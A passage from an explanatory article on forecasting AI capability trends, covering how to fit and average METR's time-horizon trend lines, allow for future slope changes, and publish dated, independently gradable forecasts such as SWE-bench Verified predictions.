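| Allow a one in three chance that the doubling time changes to 88.6 or 196.5 days halfway to the milestone | A future change in slope | Spread of dates for the work month is about 50% wider |
| Average METR's three fits | Choosing the wrong fitting period | Work-month date is 39 days late if the middle fit is right |

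Halving the data can make a trend line's slope much less precise, because precision depends on how far apart the points are as well as how many there are. Other fields have far more data. In *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019), the best period for fitting a model of monthly inflation was 10 to 20 years, or 120 to 240 observations. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) presents a method for choosing the period from the data, which reduced accuracy only slightly in simulations where nothing changed. But the method is designed for large panels of variables, and METR's trend since 2023 is based on about a dozen systems.

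METR's error bars are too wide to show whether the newest system is above the trend line because of a real advance or because the test tasks happened to suit it. Starting a forecast somewhere between the system's measured result and the trend line is therefore a reasonable compromise.

Of the methods in the table, only an explicit probability of a future break accounts for one that hasn't happened yet. Including the one in three chance of a break raises the standard deviation of the work-month date from 68 to 104 days. This wider forecast loses 0.14 per forecast on the log score if such breaks never happen and the errors follow a bell curve, while leaving breaks out loses 0.25 if they happen as often as assumed. On these numbers, including the chance of a break improves the expected score even for someone who thinks the assumption is somewhat more likely to be wrong than right.

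The exact date matters less for a break that may already have happened, because a forecast for 2028 depends on whether the pace changed and hardly at all on the month it changed. *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (2026) points out that evidence for a gradual or weak break often spreads over neighbouring dates. It therefore calculates the probability of at least one break within a span of dates, with a penalty for wide spans. This method would suit the 2024 speed-up, whose estimated date has a 90% interval of 17 months.

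Averaging limits the damage from a bad choice of curve. The average of METR's three fits puts the work month 689 days after Opus 4.5. If one of the fits is right, the average is off by at most 287 days, while the wrong fit could be off by as much as 536 days. A forecaster can also give more weight to curves that have done well lately. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) explains that using only recent results reduces bias from before a break but makes the weights noisier. In its simulation with breaks, two methods that set weights from the last 20 or 40 forecasts were more robust than a plain average. No model of AI progress has 20 independent scored forecasts yet, so equal weights are a sensible default.

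### Forecasts that other people can grade

A forecast can be graded only if its author specifies in advance how it will be resolved, including details that seem minor. Pimpale and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple agent software, while the best public software reached 62% with the same model. They therefore published two forecasts for January 2026, 54% for simple software and 87% for the best available. These differ by 33 points, so a forecast of "the score on SWE-bench Verified" that didn't specify the software could have been judged right or wrong depending on which software was used.

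Costa says a defensible dated forecast should report its exact target, the benchmark version and how it connects to earlier versions, the system's tools and computing budget, and how far the sources depend on one another. It should also include a frozen backtest, scored by a proper scoring rule or by interval coverage, that still works after the measurements change. Few AI forecasts come close to this. Pimpale and colleagues published their code, a backtest and dated predictions, and Ho and colleagues published code and a replay. The AI Futures Project published its simulation and graded its own scenario, but changed the set of predictions between one grading and the next.

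Graders who didn't make a forecast have less reason to favour it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions stress-test influential models and compare their predictions with outcomes as evidence comes in, and that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Public forecasting platforms already do some of this, since they record dated probabilities and each platform scores all its forecasters by the same rule. Waghmare and Ziegel report that Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus the log score.

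Sarma and colleagues warn that someone can be well calibrated on next year's benchmark scores and poorly calibrated on the arrival of human-level AI. Short-range results can still help to choose between long-range models, but only if the models' predictions differ early. Suppose one model has time horizons doubling every 130.8 days, while another starts at the same pace but has each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. After a year, the second model's horizon is only 24% longer, a difference much smaller than the error in measuring a single system's horizon. After two years, it is 4.5 times as long.

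Modellers should publish what their models imply for the next year or two and identify the quantities on which rival models differ most. The research speed-up was a good choice because the AI Futures Project's model produced a clear result within three months, although outsiders can't measure the speed-up well. Sarma and colleagues also suggest agreeing on triggers for reassessment. For example, if AI systems complete multiweek software projects on their own or automate more than half of AI research, the assumptions behind late dates would need revision. Forecasters with early dates could likewise commit to moving them later after a specified result, such as a year in which the best time horizon fails to double.
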